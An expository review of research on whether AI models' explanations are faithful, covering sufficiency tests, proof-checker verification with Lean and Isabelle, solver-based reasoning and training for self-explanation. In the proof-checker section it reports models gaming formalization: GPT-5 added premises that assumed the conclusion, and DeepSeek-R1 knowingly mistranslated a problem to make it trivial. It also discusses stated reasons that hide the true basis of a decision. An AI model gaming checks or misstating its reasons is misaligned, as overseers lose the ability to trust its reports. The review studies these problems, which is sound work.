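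Gross and Spieker describe passing as a necessary condition for giving faithful explanations. It isn't sufficient, because a true statement about the environment may have nothing to do with the decision. Suppose an agent always turns left. "It turned left because there was a hole on the right" could be accurate about the hole and still be a false explanation. The questions concern optimal behaviour, not what a particular agent responded to, although Gross and Spieker point out that a model checker can analyse a particular agent's behaviour in the same way. They also say that a pass doesn't show that a model's wording reflects its own computation.

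Passing is necessary only for explanations that justify an action by its consequences, because only those require knowledge of the environment. "This agent always turns left" is a faithful explanation, and someone could give it without knowing anything about holes.

### Comparing a model's keywords with its prompt

Fragkathoulas and Chlapanis (2024), in *Local Explanations and Self-Explanations for Assessing Faithfulness in black-box LLMs*, compared models' explanations of their own answers with a reference computed from their behaviour. They used real users' questions together with passages from Wikipedia, and kept those that GPT-4o couldn't answer without the passage. The model had to give its reasoning, the keywords in the passage that had helped it, and a short answer. The researchers then tested the passage in two steps:

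1. Split the passage into three parts and give the model each part alone. A part is "sufficient" if the model still answers correctly.
2. Split each sufficient part into five groups of words and blank out one group at a time. A group is "necessary" if the model then answers incorrectly.

Half of the score depends on whether at least one keyword lies in a sufficient part. The other half is the share of necessary groups that contain a keyword. On the 62 questions where the method worked with both models, GPT-3.5 scored 0.653 and GPT-4o 0.691. With so few questions, this difference is too small to show that GPT-4o's explanations are better, and both models are now old.

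"Sufficient" has a much weaker meaning here than in a certified reason. The test only removes the rest of the passage, which could change in many other ways. If it contained a conflicting date, for example, the model might answer differently even with the "sufficient" part unchanged. The score also doesn't penalise padding, so a model that listed every word in the passage as a keyword would get the maximum score.

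### What it would take for a model to check itself

A language model's own decisions can have an exact reference too. If the model always gives the same decision on the same form, someone can run it on every version of the form and work out its sufficient reasons from the table of decisions. This takes one run for each combination of feature values, which is 32 runs for Susan's form and 124,416 for GlassGate's.

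Getting a decision on every request can be affordable. Arunkumar and colleagues paid $3.35 for 10,190 calls to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. At that rate, one decision on each GlassGate request would cost about $41. Adding a feature with twelve values would raise the cost to about $490, and each further feature would multiply it again.

Testing a single explanation takes fewer runs than filling the whole table, because the cited features stay fixed. If the model's explanation for admitting Susan cites her exam and her grades, eight runs are enough to test whether these are sufficient for admission. For larger forms, we can sample. If 300 randomly completed forms with the cited values all get the original decision, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all such forms would get a different one. The guarantee is only probabilistic, but the number of runs doesn't depend on the size of the form.

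The requirement that the model always give the same decision on the same form is harder to meet. A set of features is sufficient only if the decision holds in every case, so the set can fail the test if the model's decision varies on a single form. In Mayne and colleagues' experiments on models' own counterfactuals, Llama 3.3 70B's income predictions were stable under 50 rewordings of the question, except for people close to the boundary between the two answers. One remedy is to run each form several times and take the majority decision, which multiplies the number of runs. The wording must also stay the same throughout. If the model writes its reasons before its decision on Susan's file, it must do so in all the other runs, because the written reasons may affect the decision.

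Researchers have already carried out parts of this plan. In *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) let small language models control a taxi, an agent on the slippery grid and a stock trader. They fixed the random seed so that each model always chose the same action in the same state, and asked it for an action in every state its choices could lead to. A model checker then computed the exact risk of disaster. For Llama 3.2 3B as the stock trader, this covered 691 states and took about 11 minutes, and the probability of bankruptcy was 15%.

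Skipping the states that a model never reaches avoids many runs, but long reasoning can take up the time saved. DeepSeek-R1 1.5B, which writes out its reasoning before answering, took more than four hours to cover 17 states of the slippery grid on a laptop processor and didn't finish the stock market task within the five-hour limit. Gross and colleagues tested whether the models' actions were safe but didn't ask the models for reasons.

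Mayne and colleagues came closest to a full self-check, because they compared models' counterfactuals with complete tables of the models' own decisions. But they measured how far each counterfactual moved from the original case, so changing someone's age by one year counted as a smaller change than changing it by thirty, whereas a contrastive explanation records only that the age has to change. They also didn't ask the models which facts were sufficient, although the answer can be worked out from their tables. The income task uses only age and education, so there are four sets of facts to test for each person: neither, age alone, education alone, or both.

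No published experiment appears to have computed a language model's own sufficient reasons from a complete table of its decisions and compared them with the reasons it states. The GlassGate scoring method would work for this without change.

Tasks without a stated rule, like the income predictions, suit this test better. Suppose the college gives a model the five facts about each applicant but not the admissions rule, and the table shows that the model admits those who passed the exam and have either high grades or work experience. Its only sufficient reason for admitting Susan is then {E, G}. If the model's stated reason is her exam and her hometown, that explanation is wrong about the model, even though it would be correct under the college's rule. If the college did give the model the rule, and the model applied it perfectly, the model could state perfect reasons just by reading the rule,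 as an outsider could, and the test would reveal nothing about self-knowledge. Even without a stated rule, a pass would show only that the stated reasons fit the model's behaviour, a limit that Kalyvas and colleagues also note for counterfactuals.

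## Checking the stated argument with a proof checker

The checks in the previous section require either an exact description of the system or many runs of it. A proof checker needs only the text of the explanation. It treats the narrated reason as an argument and tests whether the conclusion follows from the premises. The resulting certificate covers only this argument and doesn't establish how the decision depends on the facts in the file.

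Suppose a language model explains: "Applicants who passed the exam and have high grades qualify. Susan passed the exam and has high grades, so she qualifies." A program first has a language model translate this into the language of Lean, a proof assistant like Coq. Without the lines that declare the vocabulary, the translation might be:

```
axiom rule : ∀ x, PassedExam x → HighGrades x → Qualifies x
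axiom exam : PassedExam susan
axiom grades : HighGrades susan
theorem result : Qualifies susan := rule susan exam grades
```

The first three lines are premises. The last states the conclusion and proves it by applying the rule to Susan. Lean accepts this proof. If the translation had left out the line about the exam, Lean would have reported an error, and the program would have sent the error message back to the language model for another attempt.

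### Repairing the code or the explanation

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ForEx*, used this loop on explanations of logical fallacies. Fifteen models, counting versions with and without a thinking mode separately, named the fallacies in 107 statements and explained their choices. The statements came from LOGIC-Climate, a dataset of climate-related statements that people have labelled with 13 kinds of fallacy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then repaired any Lean code that failed, under instructions not to add new content to the explanation. On average, Lean accepted 36.7% of the translations at first, 91.1% after one repair and 98.65% after four. Only about a fifth of the models' labels matched the human ones.

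One of the paper's examples shows how both figures can be true. A model labels the statement "There's very strange things going on on planet Earth right now" a faulty generalization, because it draws a broad conclusion from vague evidence. The Lean version contains a rule that any such claim is a faulty generalization and an assumption that this claim is one of them, so Lean only has to combine the two. Lean can't check whether the evidence is vague or whether the rule defines the fallacy correctly, so an argument for a different label could pass just as easily. The published figures imply that Lean accepted 96% of the explanations for Claude Sonnet 4.5's own labels when the label matched the human one and 93% when it didn't. The human labels are open to question too, since one of them marks the plain statement that someone now works at a climate institute in Canberra as a fallacy.

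In *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations*, Quan, Valentino and colleagues (2025) allowed repairs to the explanation itself. They used a different proof assistant, Isabelle/HOL, to check explanations of why one text follows from another. In one example, a man and a woman are sitting on a park bench, and the conclusion is that there are people outside. The explanation includes only the fact that a man and a woman are at the park. The proof fails because there is no premise that someone at a park is outside, and the language model uses the failed step to revise the explanation.

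The table gives the results for DeepSeek-V3, the paper's best model, on 100 examples from each of three datasets. The last column shows results for an earlier system using the same model.

| Dataset | Proved at first | Proved within ten rounds | Earlier system |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI (everyday scenes) | 41% | 95% | 69% |
| QASC (science questions) | 17% | 90% | 38% |
| WorldTree (science questions with longer explanations) | 7% | 73% | 31% |

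These repairs help someone who wants a complete argument, but they are a problem when the goal is to find out whether a model gave its true reasons, because the text that passes the proof checker is no longer the text the model gave.

### Mistakes that a prover accepts

A wrong translation can make a proof easier. If a text supports only "some animals are mammals" but the translation says "all animals are mammals", the prover has a stronger premise. Quan and colleagues had a language model look for such errors. When they removed this step, the share of DeepSeek-V3's QASC translations with such an error, counted by hand, rose by ten percentage points to 35%. The share of explanations that passed also rose, from 90% to 93%.

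A prover can help detect one kind of bad translation. Anything follows from contradictory premises, so Quan and colleagues also use the prover to try to derive a plain falsehood. If the attempt succeeds, the premises contradict each other.

Other errors can be found only by comparing the translation with the original text. In *Reasoning without Gold Standards*, Xu, Quan and Freitas (2026) found that Isabelle accepted 99.7% of their final translations of e-SNLI problems, but that only 63.3% were also faithful to the text according to a language model. That model was unreliable, agreeing with human annotators on 70% of e-SNLI cases and approving 39% of the translations they considered wrong. Among the e-SNLI problems that people checked, repairs corrected the translation in 16% and made a correct one wrong in another 8%. In one case, the language model completed a chain of reasoning by adding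 a premise that someone was human, which the text didn't state.

*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) tested whether models exploit this weakness. The researchers asked GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 to translate 303 logic problems into Lean and prove them, and found no systematic cheating when the models did both in one pass. The models usually reported that they couldn't find a proof, even when the instructions encouraged them to force one.

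The results were worse when the models had to translate first and then prove the conclusion without changing the translation. GPT-5 added premises in 107 of 909 attempts, and in more than half of these it assumed the conclusion. Comparing the two stages reveals the added premises. DeepSeek-R1 made its mistakes in the first stage, where they are harder to find. In one problem, a premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion is that it won the most at the last summer Olympics. DeepSeek-R1 translated both sentences into the same formula after writing in its trace that this reading would make the theorem trivial, and the language model that checked the translations missed the mistake.

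Even with a perfect translation, a prover may reach the conclusion by a different route than the text does. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) points out that automated search looks for any proof that works, and proposes splitting the written proof into parts and formalizing each one.

*VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) checks reasoning traces in a similar way, one step at a time. If a step doesn't follow from what came before, a language model looks for a supporting premise in the source text or in common sense. For example, one trace includes the step that Charlie, born in 2005, is at most 18 in 2023. The program adds the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the year of birth. The user gets a list of everything she has to accept for the argument to work.

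With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now superseded, 45.2% of traces passed the check on a set of logic puzzles, 25.3% on biomedical questions and 15.2% on tax law. Passing was some evidence of a correct answer. On the puzzles, 94.1% of the traces that passed had the right answer, compared with 75.8% of all traces, but on the biomedical questions the difference was only about three percentage points. Failing the check was much weaker evidence of a wrong answer; in tax law, about five out of six traces with correct answers failed.

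A trace may also fail to establish its correct answer even when nearly all its steps are valid. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) examined 1,768 traces with correct answers from a model rewarded only for its answers. Of the roughly 89,000 statements in these traces, 94.6% were logically valid, but in about one in ten traces, the statements before the answer did not establish it.

### A valid argument that was not the reason

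Even if the translation is perfect and the prover follows the text step by step, the argument may still be unrelated to the decision.

Suppose again that a language model doesn't know the college's rule, and that the model in fact admits anyone who passed the exam and comes from a rich hometown. Its stated argument for admitting Susan is that she passed the exam and has high grades. Both facts are true, and so is the general premise, since the college's rule admits everyone who passed the exam and has high grades. The translation into Lean is correct, and Lean accepts the proof.

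The model would have admitted Susan even with low grades. It would also refuse an applicant from a modest hometown with Susan's actual exam result and grades, although the argument applies to that applicant word for word. The proof checker can't detect this, because the Lean file contains premises about Susan and about who qualifies, but none about the model. Huang and colleagues say that a pass in ForEx certifies only that the translated conclusion follows from the encoded premises. A sufficiency check on the input features would produce the refused applicant as a counterexample.

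The proof checker can also reject a true account. "I admitted her because she passed the exam and comes from a rich hometown" describes this model correctly, but it is incomplete as an argument for admitting Susan because it doesn't say that people with those two advantages qualify. A repair program might add that premise, or it might replace the hometown with a more acceptable-sounding reason, which would make the explanation unfaithful.

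### Letting a solver compute the answer

A language model can write a valid argument and then give an answer that doesn't follow from it, because it produces both the reasoning and the answer. *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues, 2023) begins with an extreme example about a man selling his Lego sets. The model calculates that he must have had $200, then answers that he has 0 sets left, a number that none of its steps produced.

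Their remedy is to have ordinary software, rather than the language model, produce the final answer. The model translates the question into a program with explanatory comments, and the software runs it. If three cars are in a car park and two more arrive, the program sets one variable to 3 and another to 2, then adds them. Those lines produce the answer, 5, and changing either number would change it. The design therefore guarantees that the answer depends on the written steps, whereas researchers can only test for this in ordinary reasoning traces by editing them.

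Lyu and colleagues mainly used Codex, an OpenAI model that has since been withdrawn. Compared with an ordinary chain of thought, the method raised accuracy from 63.3% to 72.3% on school mathematics and from 48.5% to 58.9% on questions about family relationships. On multi-step general-knowledge questions, accuracy fell from 72.5% to 63.0%, partly because Codex made syntax errors in a less common programming language. When Codex, instead of software, had to work out the results of its mathematics programs, accuracy fell by 50.8 percentage points, so much of the method's accuracy in mathematics depended on the software.

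The guarantee covers the code but not the comments, and in their main experiments Lyu and colleagues didn't force the two to agree. A comment could read "check the academic record" above a line that tests the hometown. The code can also be wrong even when it is the true basis of the answer. One program correctly output that Karachi was part of Alexander the Great's conquests, but relied on the false claim that Pakistan includes Afghanistan and India.

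A program also explains little if the model did the reasoning before writing it. In *Training Language Models to Use Prolog as a Tool*, Mellgren, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2025) trained a small model to solve mathematical problems with Prolog, a logic programming language. Versions rewarded mainly for correct answers learned to reason in ordinary prose and use Prolog only for the last calculation. Rewarding the program's structure produced code that people could audit, but lowered accuracy. In Susan's case, the extreme would be a program containing only the line "admit = true", which would completely determine the verdict without explaining it.

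### Why the model wrote that program

Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that the translation itself remains opaque. Suppose the college's model writes a program for each applicant. Susan's is:

```
admit = passed_exam and high_grades
```

This line produced her admission, and her hometown isn't in it. For an applicant with the same exam result and grades from a modest hometown, the model might write:

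```
admit = passed_exam and high_grades and work_experience
```

Each program is a faithful explanation of how the software reached its verdict. Neither reveals that the hometown determined which program the model wrote.

One way to limit this freedom is to have people write the rules. *Reasoners or Translators?* (Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues, 2026) does this for US tax law. A language model translates the facts of a case into Prolog, and the Prolog system calculates the tax by applying a human-written version of the statute. When the researchers changed numbers in the cases and the rules, such systems were more robust than language models answering directly.

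The table gives the percentages of right and wrong answers from *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, a 2025 paper in which the system could decline to answer if the program failed its checks. The remaining cases had no answer.

| Model | Direct answer: right, wrong | Model translates the law and the case: right, wrong | People supply the law: right, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
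| GPT-5 | 76, 24 | 53, 13 | 50, 2 |
| o3 | 56, 44 | 75, 15 | 68, 7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74, 26 | 38, 10 | 19, 2 |

GPT-5 made far fewer errors with rules written by people, but left almost half of the cases unanswered. Only o3 answered more cases correctly with programs than without them.

If the college fixed its rule this way, the model would only have to fill in five values for each applicant, and anyone could compute the sufficient reasons for the resulting decision. But those reasons would depend on the values the model had recorded. An application letter might describe someone's grades as "mostly good", and the model might record this as high grades for an applicant from a rich town and low grades for one from a modest town. To detect this, the college would have to test the model on pairs of letters that are identical except for the hometown.

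## Training models to state reasons that hold

Repairing one explanation does not change the model that wrote it, so the model's next explanation may have the same fault. Training changes the model itself by adjusting its parameters. In *supervised* training, the model learns to reproduce example answers. In *reinforcement learning*, it produces its own answers, a program scores them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Both methods need examples or scores that are more reliable than the model's current explanations.

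### Copying the deletion algorithm

A program can compute every sufficient reason for each decision made by GlassGate, the set of rules for an AI agent's requests, so exact examples are available for training. Arunkumar and colleagues used them to train Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model with 4 billion parameters. Before training, the model didn't find an exact reason in any of 64 test cases, even when told to remove unnecessary features.

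Each training example was a full record of the deletion algorithm's run on one request, with a check of each of the ten features and a one-line rationale for each check.

After training on 2,000 such records, the model gave an exact reason in 92% of the 64 test cases. Claude Haiku 4.5, a much more capable model, did so in 81% of the same cases, but the sample is too small to be sure of the difference.

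The researchers also trained copies of the small model on records of Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 solving 148 cases. They kept only records that ended in an exact reason, so the reasons in them were as correct as the algorithm's. For a fair comparison, they trained other copies on 148 of the algorithm's records. They repeated both versions three times with different random seeds.

| Teacher (148 records) | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
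|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion algorithm | 69% exact | 88% exact | 97% exact |
| Claude models | 53% exact | 41% exact | 36% exact |

The algorithm was the better teacher in every run, probably because it follows the same routine each time. The Claude models chose their experiments case by case, and a small model can copy a routine more easily than a series of judgments. The runs also vary so much that the benefit of more records is uncertain. Only one run used 2,000 records, and its result of 92% is within the range of results from runs with 148 records.

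Copying a routine works less well when the task changes. Arunkumar and colleagues took the model trained on 2,000 records and tested it on three published policies with three, seven and ten features. Its answers were sufficient in 94% of cases but exact in only 48%, while Haiku was exact in every case it was given. The algorithm-taught models still made about ten checks on the policy with three features, where three would have been enough.

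The 94% is also less impressive than it looks, because the untrained model's answers were already sufficient in 85% of cases on these policies. That rate was high because the model cited about three more features than necessary, an excess that training roughly halved. In a reverse experiment, a model trained on the published policies was exact in 92% of cases on those policies and in 28% on GlassGate.

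### Why an exact score still rewarded padding

Reinforcement learning might teach a model to search well instead of following a fixed routine. Arunkumar and colleagues started from a model taught by the Claude records. At each step, it made four attempts to explain the same decision, a program scored them against the full list of sufficient reasons, and the training strengthened the attempts that scored above the group's average. The original formula was:

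> reward = 0.10 × answered + 0.05 × unforced + 0.25 × recall + 0.15 × precision + 0.25 × sufficient + 0.20 × exact − 0.01 × number of probes

Each of "answered", "unforced", "sufficient" and "exact" is either 1 or 0. An answer is unforced if the model finished by itself. Precision is the share of cited features that are relevant. Recall is the share of required features that the answer cites.

Within 25 steps, the average reward had risen by 0.012, but the share of exact answers had fallen from 58% to 33% on the 24 requests used to monitor training. The average answer now had 2.0 features more than the shortest sufficient reason, up from 0.5. The researchers then changed the weights and added a penalty for surplus features:

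> reward = 0.05 × answered + 0.05 × unforced + 0.10 × recall + 0.15 × precision + 0.15 × sufficient + 0.50 × exact − 0.05 × surplus − 0.005 × number of probes

We can see the difference by scoring some possible answers for the blocked email described earlier. The only sufficient reason for that block is the tool, the destination and the credentials together. The table assumes that the model finished by itself and made no probes.

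| Answer | Original formula | Corrected formula |
|---|---|---|
| Tool, destination, credentials (exact) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tool, destination, credentials, personal data (padded) | 0.76 | 0.41 |
| All ten features (heavily padded) | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| Tool, destination, personal data (insufficient) | 0.42 | 0.27 |

Suppose the model has the padded answer with four features and hasn't identified which one to remove. Under the original formula, removing one at random scores 1.00 a quarter of the time and 0.42 otherwise, an average of 0.56. Leaving the answer padded scores 0.76, so the formula favours padding. Under the corrected formula, removing a feature at random scores 0.45 on average, slightly more than the 0.41 for the padded answer. A model that used its sufficiency checks well could identify the feature to remove, but this model often failed to find the exact reason.

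The corrected formula no longer rewarded padding, but it didn't produce a better explainer. The share of exact answers rose from 63% to 83% on the 24 monitoring requests. On the 64 test cases, which the researchers had kept separate, it rose from 53% to 56%, a gain of only two cases.

Before the training, the model averaged 3.5 probes and 25.5 checks per case. Afterward, it made no probes and used all 30 turns for checks. This may be partly due to the formula, which penalizes probes but not checks. The deletion algorithm needs only ten checks. The model used three times as many and still chose them badly.

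In a second run, with the same formula and a separately trained starting model, exact answers fell to 6%, with 3.5 surplus features on average. The reward fell too, so the model had lost the skill rather than found a way to exploit the formula. The researchers also tried to improve the model that had reached 92%. All four attempts in every group received the same score, so none was above average and the training had nothing to strengthen.

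The checker made no mistakes in any of these runs, but that only guarantees that each answer received the score the formula assigns to it. The formula can still reward the wrong thing, and a score given at the end doesn't identify which check the model should have made earlier. These were short runs on a small model, using free graphics processors, so longer training might achieve more.

### Rewarding a model for mentioning what influenced it

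GlassGate is a separate program, so a model can learn to explain GlassGate's decisions without learning anything about its own. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues used a reward based on the model's own behaviour. They inserted a word or phrase into a question, as in the Phi-CCT test, and a program checked whether the model's explanation contained it. The reward was 1 if the insertion changed the model's answer and the program found it in the explanation, or if neither happened, and 0 otherwise.

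The insertions in the training data were either random words, such as "smilingly", or opinions, such as "My teacher believes the answer is C." Half of the insertions influenced the answer, so a model that always or never mentioned them would be right only half the time.

The table gives Phi-CCT, the correlation between influence and mention, for the two models the researchers trained, each with 8 billion parameters. The last column shows results on datasets they left out of training.

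| Model and type of insertion | Before training | After training | After training, new datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, opinions | 0.038 | 0.664 | 0.246 |
| Llama 3.1, random words | 0.048 | 0.536 | 0.070 |
| Qwen3, opinions | 0.058 | 0.607 | 0.691 |
| Qwen3, random words | 0.210 | 0.404 | 0.093 |

Training on opinions carried over to new datasets, especially for Qwen3, but training on random words hardly did. Transfer between the two types of insertion was also weak. Training on opinions raised Llama's score for random words from 0.048 to 0.178, while training on random words raised its score for opinions only to 0.057. Qwen3's scores barely changed in either direction. The paper's text attributes Llama's 0.178 to transfer in the opposite direction, contradicting its table.

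Cheah and colleagues also tried supervised training, teaching models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. The correlation between the models' replies and the truth rose above 0.5 for the type of insertion used in training, although the paper's text and table give different exact figures. But when asked to explain an answer, these models still tended to leave out the influential word or say that it had no effect.

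Disclosure is hard to score. In one example, a woman poses as a football player, and the question is whether it follows that "a model is smilingly doing a shoot". Qwen3 answered yes when "smilingly" was left out, but "maybe" when it was included, explaining that the text doesn't say anything about smiling. That explanation names the influence, but it got no reward because the program checked for the word "smilingly". After training on opinions, the same model gave nearly the same explanation with "smilingly" included, and got full marks. Some of the measured improvement may therefore come from repeating the inserted word. The trained models didn't copy noticeably more of the question overall, but their explanations became shorter.

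It is also unclear whether the explanations describe the original model or the trained one. Cheah and colleagues recorded the influences once, before training, which can change a model's answers. A word that swayed the original model may therefore no longer sway the trained one, and the researchers didn't measure how often this happened.

### Explanations constructed by deleting words

Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, built example explanations from a model's behaviour and used them for supervised training. For each text, they blanked out one word at a time and recorded how far the probability of the model's answer fell. For example, if the model classified "I hate waking up early" as "negative", and blanking out "hate" caused the largest drop, they used "hate" as the explanation.

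They used the same word to build explanations in two other styles. In one, the model repeats the sentence with the word blanked out. In the other, it replaces the word to reverse its answer, as in "I love waking up early." An explanation passes the test if the model's answer changes when it reads the edited sentence.

The researchers trained two models from the Tulu 2 family, which is based on Llama 2 and now old, on 50,000 constructed explanations at a time. The share of explanations that passed rose in 15 of the 18 combinations of model, task and style. For the larger model, with 13 billion parameters, the results on short social media posts were:

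- Naming the most important word: from 14% to 26%.
- Blanking it out: from 11% to 20%.
- Replacing it: from 30% to 60%.

In the worst case, the share fell by about five percentage points. Training the models on correct answers to the original questions, without explanations, gave no comparable improvement, so the improvement came from the explanations. Practice in one style often helped with the others, and models that learned to name words in social media posts also got somewhat better at naming them in news headlines and pairs of sentences.

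Most explanations still failed, and so did most of the training examples. Depending on the model and style, only 30% to 44% of the constructed explanations for social media posts passed the test. One reason is overdetermination. If a post contains both "hate" and "awful", the model may still answer "negative" when one of them is removed, so no single word can pass the test.

The same problem affects the reward based on influence and mention. Suppose the college rewarded its model for mentioning a fact exactly when changing that fact alone would change the decision. Changing only Susan's grades or only her hometown wouldn't change her admission, so the highest-scoring explanation would be "She passed the exam", which is not sufficient. "She passed the exam and has high grades" is a certified reason, but the model would be penalized for mentioning the grades. In cases like Susan's, this reward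 would train a model to omit part of every true reason.

### Networks that output a sufficient set

A training signal based on sufficiency avoids this problem because it changes all the unmentioned features together. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, trained neural networks to produce such a set with every prediction. Besides its usual output, the network gives each feature a number between 0 and 1, and the features with at least 0.5 form the explanation. During training, the program keeps those features, changes the others, and runs the network again. It then adjusts the network to reduce a total of three penalties:

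> total = prediction error + λ × change in the prediction + ξ × size of the explanation

The weights λ and ξ balance the terms. Without the last penalty, the network could satisfy the second term by putting every feature in the explanation. If the last penalty is too heavy, the explanations become too small to determine the prediction.

Bassan and colleagues changed the other features in different ways. For the images in the table below, they used an *attack*, a search for small changes to the remaining pixels that would alter the prediction. For texts, they replaced the remaining words with a blank symbol or random words. The text classifiers were versions of BERT, an older language model used mainly to sort texts rather than write them.

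| Task | Size of explanation (share of input) | Passed the sufficiency test | Approximate time | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1.4% | 99.3% | 0.000001 s | +0.2 |
| Small photographs | 13.0% | 90.4% | 0.00001 s | −2.0 |
| Larger photographs | 0.5% | 80.9% | 0.0001 s | −4.7 |
| Film reviews, blanks | 29.0% | 98.1% | 0.001 s | −0.9 |
| Film reviews, random words | 49.7% | 95.7% | 0.001 s | −0.9 |
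| Sentence pairs, blanks | 39.0% | 95.9% | 0.001 s | −0.3 |
| Sentence pairs, random words | 53.7% | 95.4% | 0.001 s | −0.6 |

The most striking result is how quickly the trained network explains its predictions. It produces each explanation along with the prediction, so it needs almost no extra time. Anchor, one of the programs whose explanations often failed the exact check described earlier, took about two minutes for each of the larger photographs, and another program took more than four. However, training the network this way takes at least twice as much computation as usual.

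None of these explanations comes with a proof. An explanation of an image passed if the attack failed to find a counterexample, but one might still exist. Even by this weaker standard, about a fifth of the explanations for the larger photographs failed. An explanation of a text passed if the prediction stayed the same under the particular replacements tried. For a small network, a verifier could check the explanations and certify some of them, which would be easier than searching for certified reasons from scratch.

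On the digits, an average explanation has about 11 of the 784 pixels, far fewer than the certified digit explanations described earlier. But this training can reduce the penalties either by selecting better pixels or by making the network less sensitive to the pixels left out. The explanations may therefore be short partly because the network is harder to disturb, whereas the comparison programs were explaining ordinary networks without this training.

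Changing the network to make it easier to explain isn't necessarily a fault. A college might accept a slightly less accurate system to get shorter reasons. But the changed network would be a different system, and its reasons would not explain decisions the old one had already made.

### Explaining another system and reporting on oneself

A model that explains GlassGate well has learned to investigate a program from the outside. To explain its own decisions, it could run similar experiments on itself, or it could use information it already has inside it. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested whether this internal information helps a model explain itself better than an outsider can in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*.

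Researchers gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "Hint: B" and recorded how its answer changed when they removed the hint. They then trained a copy of Qwen3-8B and a copy of Llama-3.1-8B to predict these changes from the question alone. To be correct, a prediction had to state whether the answer would change and what the new answer would be. The trained Qwen was correct 83.4% of the time and the trained Llama 58.1%. Without this training, Qwen was correct only 8.9% of the time and predicted a change in 8.6% of cases.

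The trained Qwen was explaining an earlier, frozen copy of itself, and the two copies are nearly the same model. If the trained one works out its own answer to the question without the hint, it will usually get the answer the frozen one would give. Its advantage therefore doesn't require anything like human introspection.

Researchers still disagree about how much models can observe about themselves. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found that a model's own explanations were more informative than an outsider's even for Gemma 3 models, which don't write a separate reasoning trace, so the advantage can't come only from reading that trace. In response to studies in which models describe their own internal activity, *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) argues that such an advantage follows from the models' design, because a model already works with its own internal codes, while another model must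 first learn to translate them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, cites a finding that models are no better at guessing the randomness setting used for their own output than the one used for another model's. For someone who wants true reasons, though, the accuracy of the reports matters more than whether they count as introspection.

A model's reports also have to stay accurate when training changes its behaviour. Cheah and colleagues left open whether they do, and Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Introspective Coupling*. They trained Qwen3-8B to say how its answers would change without a hint or some other cue, using labels recorded from the original model, while penalising it for moving away from its original answers. Its behaviour still shifted somewhat, so some of the old labels were wrong for the trained model.

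In those cases, the model's explanations usually fitted its new behaviour instead of the labels it had learned from. This happened 79% of the time for multiple-choice questions with hints, 82% for judgments about people's conduct, and 63% for decisions on whether to refuse a request. Without the penalty, the model's behaviour changed more, and its explanations fitted the original model better than the current one.

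The labels could also come from a different model. When Guo and colleagues trained Qwen on labels from Llama, which matched Qwen's behaviour in only 53% of cases, Qwen still described itself better than it described Llama. But its accuracy about itself fell from 88% to 69%, so better labels still help. In another experiment, the researchers taught the model answers to nonsense questions without explanations, and it could then say how a hint affected 90.5% of those answers.

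These results make outdated labels less worrying, provided that training doesn't change the model's decisions too much. But they cover one narrow question at a time. Predicting what would happen without a hint is a different task from naming a set of facts that guarantees the answer.

No one appears to have trained a language model on certified reasons for its own decisions. The GlassGate models learned from certified reasons for another program's decisions. Among models that explain their own decisions, the BERT classifiers of Bassan and colleagues come closest. They learned to give sufficient sets for their decisions, but nobody proved that the sets were sufficient, and the classifiers output a selection of words instead of a prose explanation.

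The experiment could be done on a small scale. The college could run a model on all 32 versions of its five-fact form, compute the sufficient reasons for each decision, and train the model to state them. After each round of training, it could run the model on the 32 forms again and correct any reasons that had changed.

The college would still have to decide which reasons to reward. The GlassGate score gives full marks for any one sufficient reason. A model whose decisions followed the college's rule could explain Susan's admission by her exam and grades every time without losing marks for leaving out her hometown. The model could also learn this habit by copying the deletion algorithm, because the order in which the algorithm tries to drop features determines which reason it finds. To teach the model to disclose the hometown, the college would have to reward the complete reason: Susan passed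 the exam, and either her grades or her hometown was then enough.
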